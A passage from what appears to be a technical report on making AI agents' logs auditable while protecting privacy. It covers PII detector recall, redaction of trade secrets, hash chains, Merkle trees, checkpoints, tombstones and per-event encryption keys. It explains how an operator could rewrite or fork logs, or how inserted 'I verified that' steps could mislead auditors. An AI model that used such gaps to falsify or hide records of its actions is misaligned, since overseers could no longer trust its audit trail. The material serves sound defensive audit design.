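In two of the three losses, the export recorded that the software had failed to read a file but omitted the file's column-separator setting. In the third, the amounts didn't add up only because the workflow had selected the wrong customer's transactions. The comparison facts correctly recorded the mismatch, but the program treated it as a separate problem and couldn't choose between two equally good repairs. With pseudonyms, the transaction identifiers showed that these were different records, so the program ignored the amounts.

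All three losses were abstentions, so the program never made a wrong repair. In an audit, the equivalent would be a verdict of "undecidable", which is much less harmful than a false accusation. But comparison facts, like any selective record, limit the auditor to the comparisons that were recorded, whereas pseudonyms allow new ones. The facts also help only if a program can use them. A small language model that tried to name the faults from the exports got 30 of 144 right with facts and 26 with metadata alone, a difference that could easily be chance.

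#### Linking runs to each other

Pseudonyms can also reveal more than facts about whether two runs concern the same customer, which could let an attacker build a profile without knowing the customer's name. Xu and colleagues measured how well an attacker could tell pairs of runs with the same customer and input from other pairs, using AUC, where 0.5 is guessing. When pseudonyms used one key for all runs, the AUC was 1.0 in every workflow. With a new key for each run, it was 0.96 in the reporting workflow, compared with 0.66 for facts. In the other two workflows, per-run keys and facts scored the same, 0.88 in one and 0.5 in the other.

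A new key should make the tokens in different runs unrelated, so the high score probably comes from something else in the export. The researchers don't identify a likely source. The attacker could also use hashes of the data, but the researchers didn't test how much these contributed.

Investigators sometimes want to link runs, for example to find out whether one attacker has targeted several agents. *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that links runs on redacted logs. Redacting the prompts reduced the program's AUC from 0.82 to 0.78 in the main synthetic test and from 0.70 to 0.58 on logs from one real agent framework. Redacting tool arguments and responses made little difference in the main test.

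### How often detectors miss personal data

An operator can replace the whole value of a "recipient" field without searching it for personal data, because it knows what the field contains. In emails, attachments and tool outputs, detection software must first find the names and numbers in the text. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) points out that no method can replace an item the detector missed, so using realistic substitutes doesn't avoid this problem.

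A detector's *recall* is the share of sensitive items it finds. *Mind the Gap* (Zafar and Nowaczyk, 2026) compared recall on 100 tidy examples and 560 messy ones with missing punctuation, abbreviations, typing errors or mixed languages. The table shows some results for Presidio, which combines fixed patterns with a model for names, and for the same small Qwen model.

| Type of data | Presidio, tidy text | Presidio, messy text | Qwen, tidy text | Qwen, messy text |
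|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Social Security numbers | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.922 |
| People's names | 0.967 | 0.951 | 0.733 | 0.777 |
| Credit card numbers | 0.900 | 0.700 | 1.000 | 0.543 |
| Places | 0.725 | 0.457 | 0.938 | 0.471 |

Detectors do well on data with a fixed format and badly on places, which are what would identify the bakery. The examples came from templates filled with invented details, including unusual place names, which may have made the places harder to find. But the researchers also counted a partial match as a success. If a detector finds only half of an address, the other half stays in the record, so redaction would probably do worse than the scores in the table.

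Even a low miss rate matters in a long document. If the spreadsheet in the email case lists 40 people and the detector finds 95% of names, it will miss two on average. The chance that it finds all 40 is 0.95^40, or about 13%, if the misses are independent.

Detectors also differ in how much of the most sensitive data they find. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages. In the most sensitive category, which covers health, religion and criminal offences as well as details such as dates of birth, Presidio found 7% of the items, GPT-4.1 found 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77%. For partial mentions, such as initials or the last four digits of a number, Presidio found 2% and Claude 84%. The large models are clearly better, and newer ones may be better still, but the operator has to send them the full text of every record and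 pay for them to read it. If an outside company runs the model, redaction itself exposes the sensitive data to that company.

Detection rates on real documents vary by product. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a widely used document collection, compared four detectors with human annotations of 1,773 documents. Presidio found 97% of the documents with Social Security numbers, Google's detector 93%, Amazon's 77% and Microsoft Azure's 70%. The annotators marked eleven types of sensitive information, seven of which none of the four tools could detect.

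An operator can't simply make a detector more sensitive, because false alarms destroy evidence. Hsu and Berlin (*Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, 2026) set each detector to raise false alarms for each type of data on at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. At that setting, an NVIDIA detector found 68.5% of credit card numbers and 49.4% of Social Security numbers in a multilingual test set. Hsu and Berlin's own smaller model found 97.6% and 92.3%.

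Those figures depend on who decides what counts as personal data. Hsu and Berlin had a language model relabel the test set under their own definitions. Their model's recall for Social Security numbers was 92.3% with the new labels and 23.7% with the original ones, although its answers were identical. One of the original labels marked "YV9022888" as a passport number in a sentence that was only a reminder to bring it. Hsu and Berlin's definition required some sign in the text that the number belonged to a passport. An operator that reads "98% recall" in a product description therefore needs to know which text and which definition the seller used.

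Accuracy also depends on the type of text. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), an evaluation on 32 datasets, measured the F1 score of OpenAI's free detector, Privacy Filter. F1 combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct. The detector scored 0.86 on one synthetic set, 0.60 on customer-support text and 0.46 on synthetic medical and legal text. Agents' logs are closer to customer support than to clean test sentences.

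Most of the leaks that AgentLeak classified by type were paraphrases, which a search for names and numbers would miss. The operator should therefore assume that a redacted email still contains personal data, and should restrict access to it and delete it on schedule, as it would the original. Redaction is still worth doing because a reader of the log sees far fewer names.

### Trade secrets

Operators may also want to hide their own methods. Companies give agents *skills*, which are packages of instructions and scripts that can include proprietary formulas, thresholds and checks. A detailed log shows how the agent used them. *REDACT* (Xu, He and Fung, 2026) presents a tool that removes such secrets from a log before the log's owner publishes it. The paper is unrelated to the benchmark of the same name.

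A language model reads the company's skill files and lists the protected items, and a person removes duplicates. A model then rewrites the agent's steps in more general terms, keeping the final answer, the order of the steps and the evidence that tools ran. The software rejects the rewrite if the final answer has changed.

The researchers tested this on 75 long tasks in fields such as finance, chemistry and engineering. Agents passed 68.0% of the checks on their work without any skill files and 76.5% with the original files. Agents that had only skills extracted from unprotected logs passed 73.5%, so much of the secret files' value could be recovered from the logs. After the tool processed the logs, the figure dropped to 67.5%, about the same as with no skills. The tool still left 29.4% of the protected items in the logs.

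The rewritten logs kept between 91.0% and 96.6% of the final answers, tool names, file paths and output fields that the researchers counted as audit evidence. Even so, two people who rated 50 rewritten logs for how useful they would be in an audit gave them an average of only 6.48 out of 10. A score of 5 or 6 means that a reader can roughly tell what the agent did but can't locate specific errors, and 7 or 8 means that the main steps are clear but some details are missing.

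The method also makes a log less trustworthy. The rewriting model is instructed not to mark where it removed something, so an auditor can't tell an original step from an altered one. If a tool call contained secret code, the model replaces it with generic code that would also run, and the log then shows a call that the agent never made. The tool can also insert a *watermark*, a harmless invented step that helps the owner recognise models trained on its logs. One kind adds a sentence beginning "I verified that" after a tool result. An auditor checking whether the agent had verified its work could mistake this for evidence that it had.

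Xu, He and Fung designed the tool for logs that a company shares with the public. These disguises help protect secrets there, but they are unacceptable in an audit record. An operator with a secret formula could instead replace it with a visible placeholder, so the auditor would know that something was missing and where to ask for it.

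## Hashes, hash chains and hashed summaries

When an operator replaces a secret or a customer's details with a visible placeholder, an auditor can ask to see the original. If the record has a hash of the original next to the placeholder, the auditor can check that the operator has produced the same document by hashing it and comparing the result with the stored hash.

### What a hash proves

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, the most common one, returns 32 bytes whether the input is a phone number or a film. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody has found two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, so an auditor can treat two files with the same hash as identical. Nobody knows how to recover an input from its hash except by guessing inputs and hashing each guess.

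The comparison is exact, so trivial differences matter. If somebody re-saves the spreadsheet after the manager approves it, the program may write a new date into the file, which changes the hash even though the figures are the same. Log entries have a similar problem, since two programs can write the same fields in different orders. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid it by hashing every entry in a binary format that allows only one order.

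*Auditable Agents* lists "hashed summaries" among its six techniques, but the name can mislead. The reader of a written summary, such as the ledgers that Nagarajan and colleagues tested, can learn that the agent emailed a spreadsheet to a consultant, for example, whereas a *hashed summary* reveals nothing about the run. It only lets somebody who already has the run check that nobody has changed it since the operator computed the hash. An operator that deletes the run and keeps the hash can still test a copy that turns up elsewhere, but it can't answer any questions about the run from the hash alone.

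An operator can combine them by putting the run's hash in the ledger. A reader who doubts the ledger can then open the run and confirm it is the one the ledger describes.

### What hashes decide in the email case

An auditor can check P1, the rule on prior approval, by comparing the recipient and the attachment's hash in the approval log with those in the log of the mail gateway, the server that passes email to the outside world. Neither log has to contain the spreadsheet. The gateway's hash is better evidence than one from the agent's log, because faulty agent software could log the hash of the approved file but send a different file.

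If the hashes differ, the agent sent a file that the manager had not approved in that exact form. On a strict reading this breaks P1, but the auditor can't tell from the hashes whether the file was swapped or harmlessly resaved. The firm can prevent most of these mismatches by having the approval system keep the approved file and pass those exact bytes to the gateway.

Hashes can also strengthen the check on P2, the sanitising rule. If the sanitiser records the hash of the file it produced, the auditor can check that the agent attached that file, rather than sanitising one copy and sending another.

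P3 stays undecidable because the hash of a harmless table of totals and the hash of a list that includes the island's only bakery both look like random characters. A reviewer has to read the spreadsheet itself, so if the consultant and the firm have both deleted it, the hash is of no use to the bakery's owner.

The operator also has to decide how much to hash together. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard log format that bans raw inputs and outputs from the record and requires a single hash of all the parameters in each tool call. For an email, that hash would cover the recipient, subject, body and attachment. If the agent corrected a typo in the body after the approval, the hash would no longer match what the manager saw, and an auditor couldn't tell whether the recipient and attachment had changed as well. P1 would then be undecidable unless the operator had kept the parameters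 in a separate system, which the draft allows. Hashing the attachment on its own avoids the problem.

### Guessing the input

A reviewer who suspects that the agent sent a particular file can hash that file and check whether the result matches the hash in the log. But an attacker can work out the value of a short field the same way, by hashing every possible value.

Suppose a log contains the hash of a customer's ten-digit phone number. An attacker can recover the number by hashing every possible phone number and looking for a match. There are at most ten billion, which takes ten seconds at a billion hashes a second, and a single modern graphics card is faster than that. A four-digit customer number has only 10,000 possible values. For email addresses, the attacker needs a list of candidates, but lists of real addresses are easy to obtain.

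Longer text is safer only if it is hard to predict. If the attacker knows that the firm's reminders differ only in the customer's name and the number of days overdue, then with 40 customers and up to 365 days, there are 14,600 possible reminders to try. A spreadsheet with hundreds of figures has far too many possible versions to try, but someone who already has a copy can still confirm that the agent sent it.

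A hash of an action's content hides the original data if the content is unpredictable, but in practice it doesn't if the content is short. If an agent looks up a customer with a tool whose only parameter is the customer's number, an attacker can recover that number from the hash of the parameters almost instantly. Sharif's draft is therefore too broad when it states that nobody can recover the original data from such a hash.

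#### Salts and keyed hashes

A *salt* is a random value that software adds to data before hashing it. If each entry has its own salt, two entries about the same phone number have different hashes, so an attacker can't test the whole log in one pass. But an attacker who can read the salts can attack each entry separately. Attacking a log of a million salted phone numbers this way would take ten million seconds, or about 116 days, at a billion tries a second. An attacker who targets one customer's entry could still recover the number within ten seconds.

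A long salt that the operator keeps secret stops the guessing, because the attacker would have to guess the salt too. A *keyed hash* has a similar effect but uses one secret key for many entries. Software can also use keyed hashes to make pseudonyms.

| Method | Can somebody with the log test guesses? | Can an auditor match a value across two logs? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain hash | Yes, for all entries in one pass | Yes |
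| Salt stored beside the hash | Yes, one entry at a time | Only by knowing or guessing the value |
| Secret salt for each entry | No | Only if the operator reveals the salts and the value |
| Keyed hash | Only with the key | Yes, if both systems use the same key |

Methods that protect customers better also make an auditor depend more on the operator to make comparisons. In the email case, the firm can use a plain hash for the attachment, because nobody could guess a whole spreadsheet and because the approval system and the gateway can each compute the hash without sharing a secret. It should use a keyed hash for anything short, such as a customer number, which someone could guess. An auditor who has the key can also test guesses, so the firm may prefer to keep the key and recompute a few hashes while the auditor watches.

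#### Whether a hash is personal data

European regulators class hashing as pseudonymisation, so hashed personal data still falls under the GDPR. The national data-protection authorities took this view in a joint opinion in 2014, partly because anyone who knows the range of possible inputs can try them all. In the United States, Federal Trade Commission staff wrote in 2024 that hashing doesn't make data anonymous and that companies shouldn't claim it does.

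In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data is not automatically personal data for everyone who holds it. It depends on whether the holder has means reasonably likely to identify the people. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The data remained personal data for the agency, which could still link the codes to names. The same test should apply to hashes, although the case was about codes.

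On that test, the plain hash of a phone number is personal data for almost anybody, because ten seconds of computing is a reasonable means of recovering the number. The status of the hash of the database rows in the email case is less clear. An outsider couldn't guess hundreds of rows, but the firm could run the same query again and get the same hash, so for the firm the hash would still relate to those customers. If the firm had erased a customer's rows everywhere, it could no longer rebuild the input, and it would have a good argument that the hash no longer related to that customer, though the law on this is not settled.

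An operator should hash each payload with a secret salt from the start, then destroy both the payload and the salt when it receives an erasure request. Replacing the payload with its hash may not be enough.

### Hash chains

A single hash protects one piece of data. In a *hash chain*, each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it, which protects the content and order of the whole log.

In the email case, the log might contain the database query, the sanitising step, the approval, the email and the delivery notice, in that order. The email's entry contains the hash of the approval's entry. If somebody later changes the approved recipient, the hash of the approval's entry changes and no longer matches the one in the email's entry. The forger can put the new hash there, but this changes the hash of the email's entry, so the hash in the delivery notice's entry has to change too. The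 forger has to rewrite every later entry in this way.

Somebody who controls the log can change an entry and rebuild the hash chain with little work. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder took about 48 microseconds to process an entry, so an operator could rebuild a chain of a million entries in under a minute. The rebuilt chain would pass every check. A chain held by the operator alone therefore protects the log only from people who can change some entries but not all, such as an employee with limited access.

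To protect the log from the operator, an outside party has to hold a *checkpoint*, a hash that summarises the log at one moment. The hash of the latest entry can serve as the checkpoint because it depends on all the earlier entries. If the operator rewrites the approval after handing over a checkpoint, the rewritten chain produces a hash that doesn't match it.

Checkpoints also help detect a *fork*, in which the operator keeps two versions of the log and shows one to the customer and the other to the regulator. Each version is a valid chain, so the customer and the regulator can discover the fork only by comparing their checkpoints with each other or with one that the operator published where both can see it.

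Checking a hash chain is slow when the log is long. To confirm that a checkpoint covers an old entry, an auditor needs data about every entry between them. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, calculated that checking a single entry in a log of 80 million would take an average of 40 million hashes, or about 800 megabytes.

### Merkle trees

A *Merkle tree* makes the check much shorter. Suppose the operator has 1,024 records.

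1. It hashes each record, which gives 1,024 hashes.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives 512.
3. It does the same with the 512 to get 256, and continues until it has one hash left, the *root*. This takes ten rounds of pairing.

The operator gives the root to an auditor as a checkpoint. To prove later that record 700 was one of the 1,024, the operator sends the auditor the record, the hash of record 699, the combined hash of records 697 and 698, the combined hash of records 701 to 704, and so on, up to the combined hash of records 1 to 512. The ten hashes are 32 bytes each, or 320 bytes in total. The auditor hashes record 700, joins the result with the first of the ten hashes, hashes the pair, and repeats this with the other nine. If the final result equals the root, nobody has changed record 700 since the operator handed over the root.

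Each doubling of the number of records adds only one hash to the proof, so a proof for about a million records has 20 hashes and takes up 640 bytes.

The proof also protects privacy, because the auditor can check one customer's record without seeing the other 1,023. It does leak a little, since the auditor receives the hash of record 699 and could guess that record's contents if they are short and predictable. Adding a secret salt to each record prevents this.

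### Trees for logs that keep growing

A plain Merkle tree works for a fixed set of records, but an agent's log keeps growing. An auditor who returns after a week needs to know whether the longer log still contains the old entries, unchanged. Crosby and Wallach designed a *history tree* for this problem. Clients send events to an untrusted logger, which computes and signs a new root after each one. Auditors demand proofs from the logger.

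In one example, a log has three entries at the auditor's first visit and seven at the second. The logger sends the auditor five hashes, which cover entries 1–2, entry 3, entry 4, entries 5–6 and entry 7. The auditor rebuilds the old root from the first two hashes and the new root from all five. If both match the roots that the logger signed, the auditor can tell that the first three entries haven't changed without reading any entries.

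Crosby and Wallach tested the design on four million events from their department's servers, repeated twenty times to make 80 million. The average proof that a randomly chosen event was in the log was about 3 kilobytes, compared with 800 megabytes for a chain. A proof that the log had only grown between two visits was 1.2 to 2.5 kilobytes, even when two million events had arrived in between.

The logger could add 1,750 events a second on one processor core, and signing the roots took 83% of the time. Moving the signing elsewhere raised the rate to 10,500 events a second. The logger could produce 8,600 proofs a second for recent events, but only 32 a second for events scattered across the whole log, because it had to fetch those from disk.

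The tree added 13.6 gigabytes to a 14-gigabyte log whose events averaged only about 175 bytes. The tree's size depends on the number of events, not their length, so it would be a small addition to an agent's log that includes payloads.

These measurements come from a computer made before 2009, and a modern one would be much faster. Crosby and Wallach also used SHA-1. In 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so an operator would now use SHA-256, whose hashes are 12 bytes longer.

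#### Readable summaries inside the tree

Crosby and Wallach also put short readable summaries in the tree. Each node, or point where two branches join, holds a hash and a summary of everything below it. In a bank's log, the summary could be the largest payment in that part. The hashes higher up also cover the summaries, so the logger can't change a summary without changing the root.

The firm in the email case could flag every external email and every node above one in the tree. If an auditor asked for all external emails in the log, the firm would send them, along with the hash and flag status of each part of the tree that contains none. The auditor can check that the omitted parts are unflagged and that the hashes and flags together produce the root hash. This proves that the list is complete for the events in the log, but not that the log contains every email the agent sent.

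This design combines a written summary with a hashed one. The flag tells the auditor something about the content, and the hash keeps the firm from altering it. The design trusts the software that submits an event to set the flag correctly. The operator also has to choose the kinds of notes when it creates the log, so an auditor can't search for something the notes don't cover. The notes can also reveal information. For example, an auditor who checks one small payment would learn the size of the largest payment in neighbouring parts of the log.

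#### Proving that a deletion was legitimate

The same notes allow what Crosby and Wallach call *safe deletion*. The logger can delete a whole branch of the tree and keep only the hash and the note at its top. For example, a rule might require the logger to keep all external emails. If the note on a deleted branch has no flag for external emails, the auditor can see that the logger deleted none.

Crosby and Wallach simulated deleting all events except those from one server. The logger kept 1.92% of the events, and the remaining tree was 2.29% of its original size. Producing that tree from four million events took 14 seconds. Some other deletion rules saved less space, because the logger has to keep a hash and a note for each deleted branch, and there are more of these branches when the kept events are scattered.

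Safe deletion has two limits for an operator with retention rules. First, the logger can no longer produce proofs for checkpoints inside a deleted stretch, so auditors have to use those checkpoints before the deletion or exchange them for later ones. Second, the notes are fixed when the event enters the log. If the notes include the type and date of each event, the firm could prove that it deleted only query results older than 30 days. But it couldn't use the notes to prove that it had spared every run with a complaint, because the complaints arrived after the notes were written.

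### Deleting one payload without breaking the chain

If the entries in a hash chain contain payloads, an operator that has to erase one customer's data will break the chain. Removing the customer's name from an entry changes that entry's hash, which then no longer matches the one stored in the next entry, so a legitimate deletion looks the same as tampering.

The best solution is to keep the payloads out of the chain. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder, the chain links small records, each containing an event number, the time, the tool's name, the hash of the payload and the hash of the previous record. The payloads are in a separate store, and the recorder can encrypt each event's payload under its own key. When the operator deletes a payload, its record stays in the chain unchanged, and every check on the chain still passes. The auditor can see that the payload existed and that the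 operator no longer has it.

The same idea works for parts of a payload. The firm could hash the email's body, subject and attachment separately, each with its own secret salt, and record the three hashes. If a customer's name appears only in the body, the firm can delete the body and its salt. The auditor can still verify the subject and the attachment, and nobody can use the remaining hash to guess the body. The firm has to set this up before the event, because a single hash can't be split afterwards.

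#### Tombstones in the Agent Audit Trail draft

In Sharif's draft, the operator instead replaces the deleted entry with a *tombstone*, which keeps the original entry's identifier, time and link to the previous entry. It also gives the reason for the deletion, the date and the type of action the entry described. Because the next entry still contains the hash of the original, the tombstone must contain that hash too. A checking program can then compare the two stored hashes instead of hashing the tombstone.

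Sharif submitted the draft to the IETF as an individual, and no working group has adopted it, so it does not have the status of a standard. The current version, dated 19 August 2026, expires on 19 February 2027 unless Sharif renews it. It still gives August 2026 as the start of the EU's logging duties, although the EU had already postponed them.

The tombstone rules also need more work. The draft's instructions for checking a chain make no exception for tombstones. A program that followed them exactly would hash the tombstone, find that the result didn't match the next entry, and report tampering. The signature check would also fail, because the tombstone keeps the original entry's signature, which covers content that no longer exists.

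A second problem is that every tombstone has the outcome "success", whatever the original outcome was. If the operator deleted an entry in which a policy check blocked the email, the log would no longer show the refusal, only that an entry of a certain type had once been there. For P1, the auditor would have to treat the approval as missing, and could ask to see the erasure request behind the deletion. Otherwise an operator could use the privacy rules to remove embarrassing entries.

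The draft is also inconsistent about privacy. One passage says a tombstone removes all personal data from the record, but another recommends that the tombstone keep the original entry's *content fingerprint*, if it had one. This is an unsalted hash of everything the entry described, so anyone who can guess the content can confirm the guess by hashing it. The draft itself tells operators to look for personal data "even in hashed form". An operator that uses tombstones for erasure requests should leave the fingerprint out.

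The hash of the whole original entry is less of a problem if the entry contained a *nonce*, a long random number that the draft recommends as protection against replayed messages. The tombstone doesn't keep the nonce, so the nonce works as a secret salt that the operator has destroyed.

### What the protection costs and which tampering it reveals

To measure the cost of each layer, Bindschaedler and colleagues started with a plain text log and added structured fields, then a hash chain, then a Merkle tree for every 100 events, and finally a checkpoint on a public blockchain. A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers maintain, so the operator can't change an entry after the network has accepted it.

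They also tampered with a 10,000-event log in ten places, including the last two entries, and checked whether the software detected the tampering. The table shows the results of both tests. A microsecond (µs) is a millionth of a second, and a millisecond (ms) is a thousandth.

| Recorder | Median time per event | 99th percentile | Bytes per event | Edits and deletions detected | Reordering detected | Forks detected |
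|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text log | 20.3 µs | 30.7 µs | 272 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Structured fields | 6.0 µs | 10.0 µs | 476 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With hash chain | 48.2 µs | 76.8 µs | 477 | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| With Merkle tree | 48.8 µs | 4.1 ms | 512 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| With outside checkpoint | 47.6 µs | 30.0 ms | 512 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The paper says the full system adds about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes to each event, but those figures are the system's totals. It added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes compared with a plain text log. Both times are negligible next to a tool call and less than a hundredth of the delay from the Aegis firewall. Times at the 99th percentile are much longer because the recorder builds a tree and signs a checkpoint after every hundredth event. An operator could do both in the background.

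The chain missed edits and deletions at one place in ten, the last entry in the log. No later entry contains that entry's hash, so there is nothing to check it against. This gap is serious because a dishonest employee will often want to change the record of what just happened. The Merkle tree caught these changes because the software had already fixed the hashes of all 100 events in the batch.

The 90% and 100% figures apply to a careless forger who changed entries without recomputing the hashes that depended on them. The fork test is closer to what a dishonest operator would do. The researchers recorded a second version of events from some point onwards, with its own valid chain and trees. The software detected none of the ten forks without an outside checkpoint and all ten with one. A chain and a tree therefore give almost no protection against the operator unless somebody else holds the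 checkpoints.

Even then, the operator can rewrite the entries it has recorded since the last checkpoint. With a checkpoint after every 100 events and one event a second, it has 100 seconds to do so. With one after every 1,000 events, it has about 17 minutes.

#### The price of a checkpoint

More frequent checkpoints cost more. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured how much computation a checkpoint needed on a test network, then estimated the price from assumed fees. For 100,000 events with a checkpoint every 100 events, the estimated cost was $2.30 on a cheap network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Fees vary a great deal, so these prices are only a rough guide.

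The operator in the earlier example, with 10,000 tasks a day and 20 events in each, would record 200,000 events a day. At the lower price, checkpoints would cost it about $1,700 a year, or about $170 if it made one checkpoint for every 1,000 events. Both are small compared with the $30,000 it would pay people to read ten runs a day.

Most operators don't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that if an operator and an auditor already agree on a trusted timestamping service or public log, that option may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain, though they didn't test these alternatives. The firm in the email case could email the latest root to its auditor every evening for almost nothing. A blockchain makes more sense when two companies' agents have dealt with each other and the companies never agreed on who would hold the checkpoints.

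These results come from synthetic events, which limits how far they apply to real runs. In a replay of five real runs of a coding agent, the full recorder added about 14 microseconds per event, but those runs contained only 38 events in total and no approvals or hand-offs. The tamper test covered ten places in one log, so "100%" means ten out of ten.

#### Signing at scale

A checkpoint needs a signature if the operator might later deny having issued it. Crosby and Wallach found that signing is much slower than hashing. Their remedy was to sign one root for several events, and they estimated that signing every sixteenth root would raise the rate from 1,750 to 17,000 events a second. Sharif's draft gives a similar ratio for current hardware, with about a hundredth of a millisecond to hash an entry and one to two milliseconds to sign it.

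Sigstore, a free service for open-source software, is a large working precedent for signing. Developers sign their releases without managing a long-term key, and Sigstore adds each signature to a public log built as a Merkle tree. npm and PyPI, the main package registries for JavaScript and Python, both support it. Anyone who downloads a package can check who signed it and that the signature is in the log.

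An operator can copy this arrangement for checkpoints, but it shouldn't publish the individual entries of an agent's log this way. Sigstore's log is permanent and public, and it can include the signer's email address. Open-source developers choose to publish their work, but the customers in the email case never agreed to appear in any log. If the operator publishes only a signed root for each batch of events, outsiders can detect a rewritten log without learning anything about the customers.

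## Encrypted records opened one at a time

A signed root lets outsiders detect a rewritten log, but an auditor who has to judge an email needs to read it. Unlike redaction, which removes part of the text, *encryption* scrambles all of it so that only somebody with the right key, a short secret number, can restore it. The operator can therefore keep the full content and wait to decide who gets a key until somebody has a reason to ask.

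In the email case, this matters most for P3, the rule against identifying customers. If the firm redacts the spreadsheet before storing it, a reviewer may never learn whether a line pointed to the island's only bakery, but if the firm encrypts it instead, the reviewer can read that line later. Encryption also doesn't rely on a detector to find the names, because it scrambles everything. But a reviewer who opens the file sees every customer in it, so the firm may still want to redact the copy it decrypts for an outsider.

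### A key for each event

The recorder that Bindschaedler and colleagues built can encrypt payloads as an option. It groups events into batches and computes keys at two levels, starting from one master secret:

batch key = HKDF(master secret, batch identifier)

event key = HKDF(batch key, event identifier)

HKDF is a standard function for deriving keys, built on hashing. It works in only one direction, so somebody with an event key can't work out the batch key or the key of any other event.

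Suppose an auditor is looking into three events out of a thousand: the sanitising step, the approval and the email. The firm sends the keys for those three, and the other 997 payloads stay closed. The auditor then checks each payload in four steps:

1. Decrypt the payload with its key.
2. Hash the result and compare it with the payload hash in the event's record, the small entry that the hash chain protects.
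3. Hash that record and use its Merkle proof to compute the batch's root.
4. Compare the root with the checkpoint that an outside party holds.

The firm can't hide a payload by sending the wrong key, because the garbled result would have the wrong hash.

The auditor can do all this only if somebody still has the encrypted payloads. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that a checkpoint doesn't guarantee this, so the parties need a separate agreement about who stores the payloads and when the operator must release keys.

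None of the five timed configurations includes encryption, so the figure of 48 microseconds per event doesn't cover it. The omission probably matters little, because an ordinary processor can encrypt a few kilobytes in microseconds.

### What the keys don't protect

Anyone who obtains a batch key can compute every event key in that batch, and the master secret opens the whole log. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore claim selective disclosure only for audits in which the operator cooperates. Encryption protects customers if a thief copies the disk, but a court could still order the operator, or anyone else who holds the keys, to hand over a batch key or the decrypted records, much as the court in the copyright case ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million chat logs.

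The event records also stay readable. They include each event's tool name, time and position in the log, which the auditor needs to choose the right three events. A hacker could use the same details to see that the firm called its debt-reminder tool forty times on Monday morning.

The payload's hash is readable too. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe it as a hash of the unencrypted payload and mention no secret salt, so someone without a key could guess a short payload and check the guess against the hash.

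### Partial disclosure before AI agents

Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey worked out an early version of partial disclosure in the 1990s. Their 1999 paper, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, describes a log for a computer that an attacker might take over. An earlier conference paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, sets out the steps.

The computer starts with a secret that it shares with a trusted machine elsewhere. It encrypts each entry with a key made by hashing the current secret together with the entry's type. It then hashes the secret to produce the next one and deletes the old one. An attacker who takes over after entry 500 finds only the secret for entry 501 and cannot use it to read the first 500. The attacker can still write false entries from then on.

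The design allows a "moderately-trusted" verifier to read selected entries. The verifier sends the trusted machine a list of the entries it wants and their types. The trusted machine kept the first secret, so it can compute every key. It checks that the log is genuine and returns keys only for entries of the types the verifier may see. If the verifier misstates an entry's type to get around its permissions, the key it receives won't decrypt the entry. The firm in the email case could use this to let an auditor read approvals and external emails but not database queries.

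Bindschaedler and colleagues' master secret offers less protection against a takeover, because it opens old entries as well as new ones. An operator could reduce the risk by keeping the master secret off the machine that runs the agent. The recorder would then hold only the current batch key and delete it when the batch closes.

Encryption also stops an auditor from searching the payloads for a customer's name. *Time-Scoped Searching of Encrypted Audit Logs* (2004) describes a scheme that lets a log's owner give an investigator limited search rights, and the investigator should learn only what the owner permits. Without something similar, the auditor has to choose which events to decrypt by their tool names and times.

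### Erasing a record by destroying its key

If the operator destroys every copy of a payload's key, the encrypted text becomes useless, even in hard-to-reach copies such as back-ups. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2026) lists deletion from back-ups among the difficulties in its report on the right to erasure.

Deleting an event key in this key hierarchy does not erase any data, because the recorder can recompute the key from the batch key. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that the operator must destroy or re-wrap the batch key. But their formula derives the batch key from the master secret, so the operator must destroy the master secret as well.

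Suppose the firm wants to erase one event from a log of 1,000, split into ten batches of 100, and keep the rest readable. It must save the nine other batch keys and the 99 other event keys from the affected batch, 108 keys in all, before it destroys the master secret and the affected batch key.

Giving each event its own random key would be simpler, because the firm could delete one key without affecting the others. At 32 bytes a key, a firm with 200,000 events a day would store about 2.3 gigabytes of keys a year. It would also have to delete the key from any backup of the key store, but the key store is much smaller than the log.

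It isn't clear that destroying a key satisfies the GDPR. The EDPB's *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) cover ledgers whose entries can't be deleted. According to the trade site PPC Land, the final guidelines accept that deleting the key makes the encrypted content unintelligible, but warn that even perfectly implemented encryption will eventually stop protecting data that stays on the ledger indefinitely. *Blockchain and GDPR* (2025), a summary of the draft guidelines by the consultancy 2B Advice, adds that encrypted data can still be personal data.

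The law firm Slaughter and May criticises the final version for not giving more guidance on when encryption amounts to effective anonymisation, given the Court of Justice's ruling on the Single Resolution Board's coded comments. Bindschaedler and colleagues make no claim about the legal effect of destroying keys, which they say depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining metadata still points to a person.

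Unlike a blockchain user, an operator that keeps its log in ordinary storage can delete the encrypted payload along with the key. It then needs key destruction only to make back-ups unreadable until they expire. Destroying the key doesn't affect copies that an auditor has already decrypted. If a court has ordered the operator to preserve a record, the operator must preserve the key too.

### Who holds the keys

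An operator that holds all the keys can refuse to open an embarrassing record or claim to have lost the key. The alternatives are to give the keys to an outside custodian or to split them.

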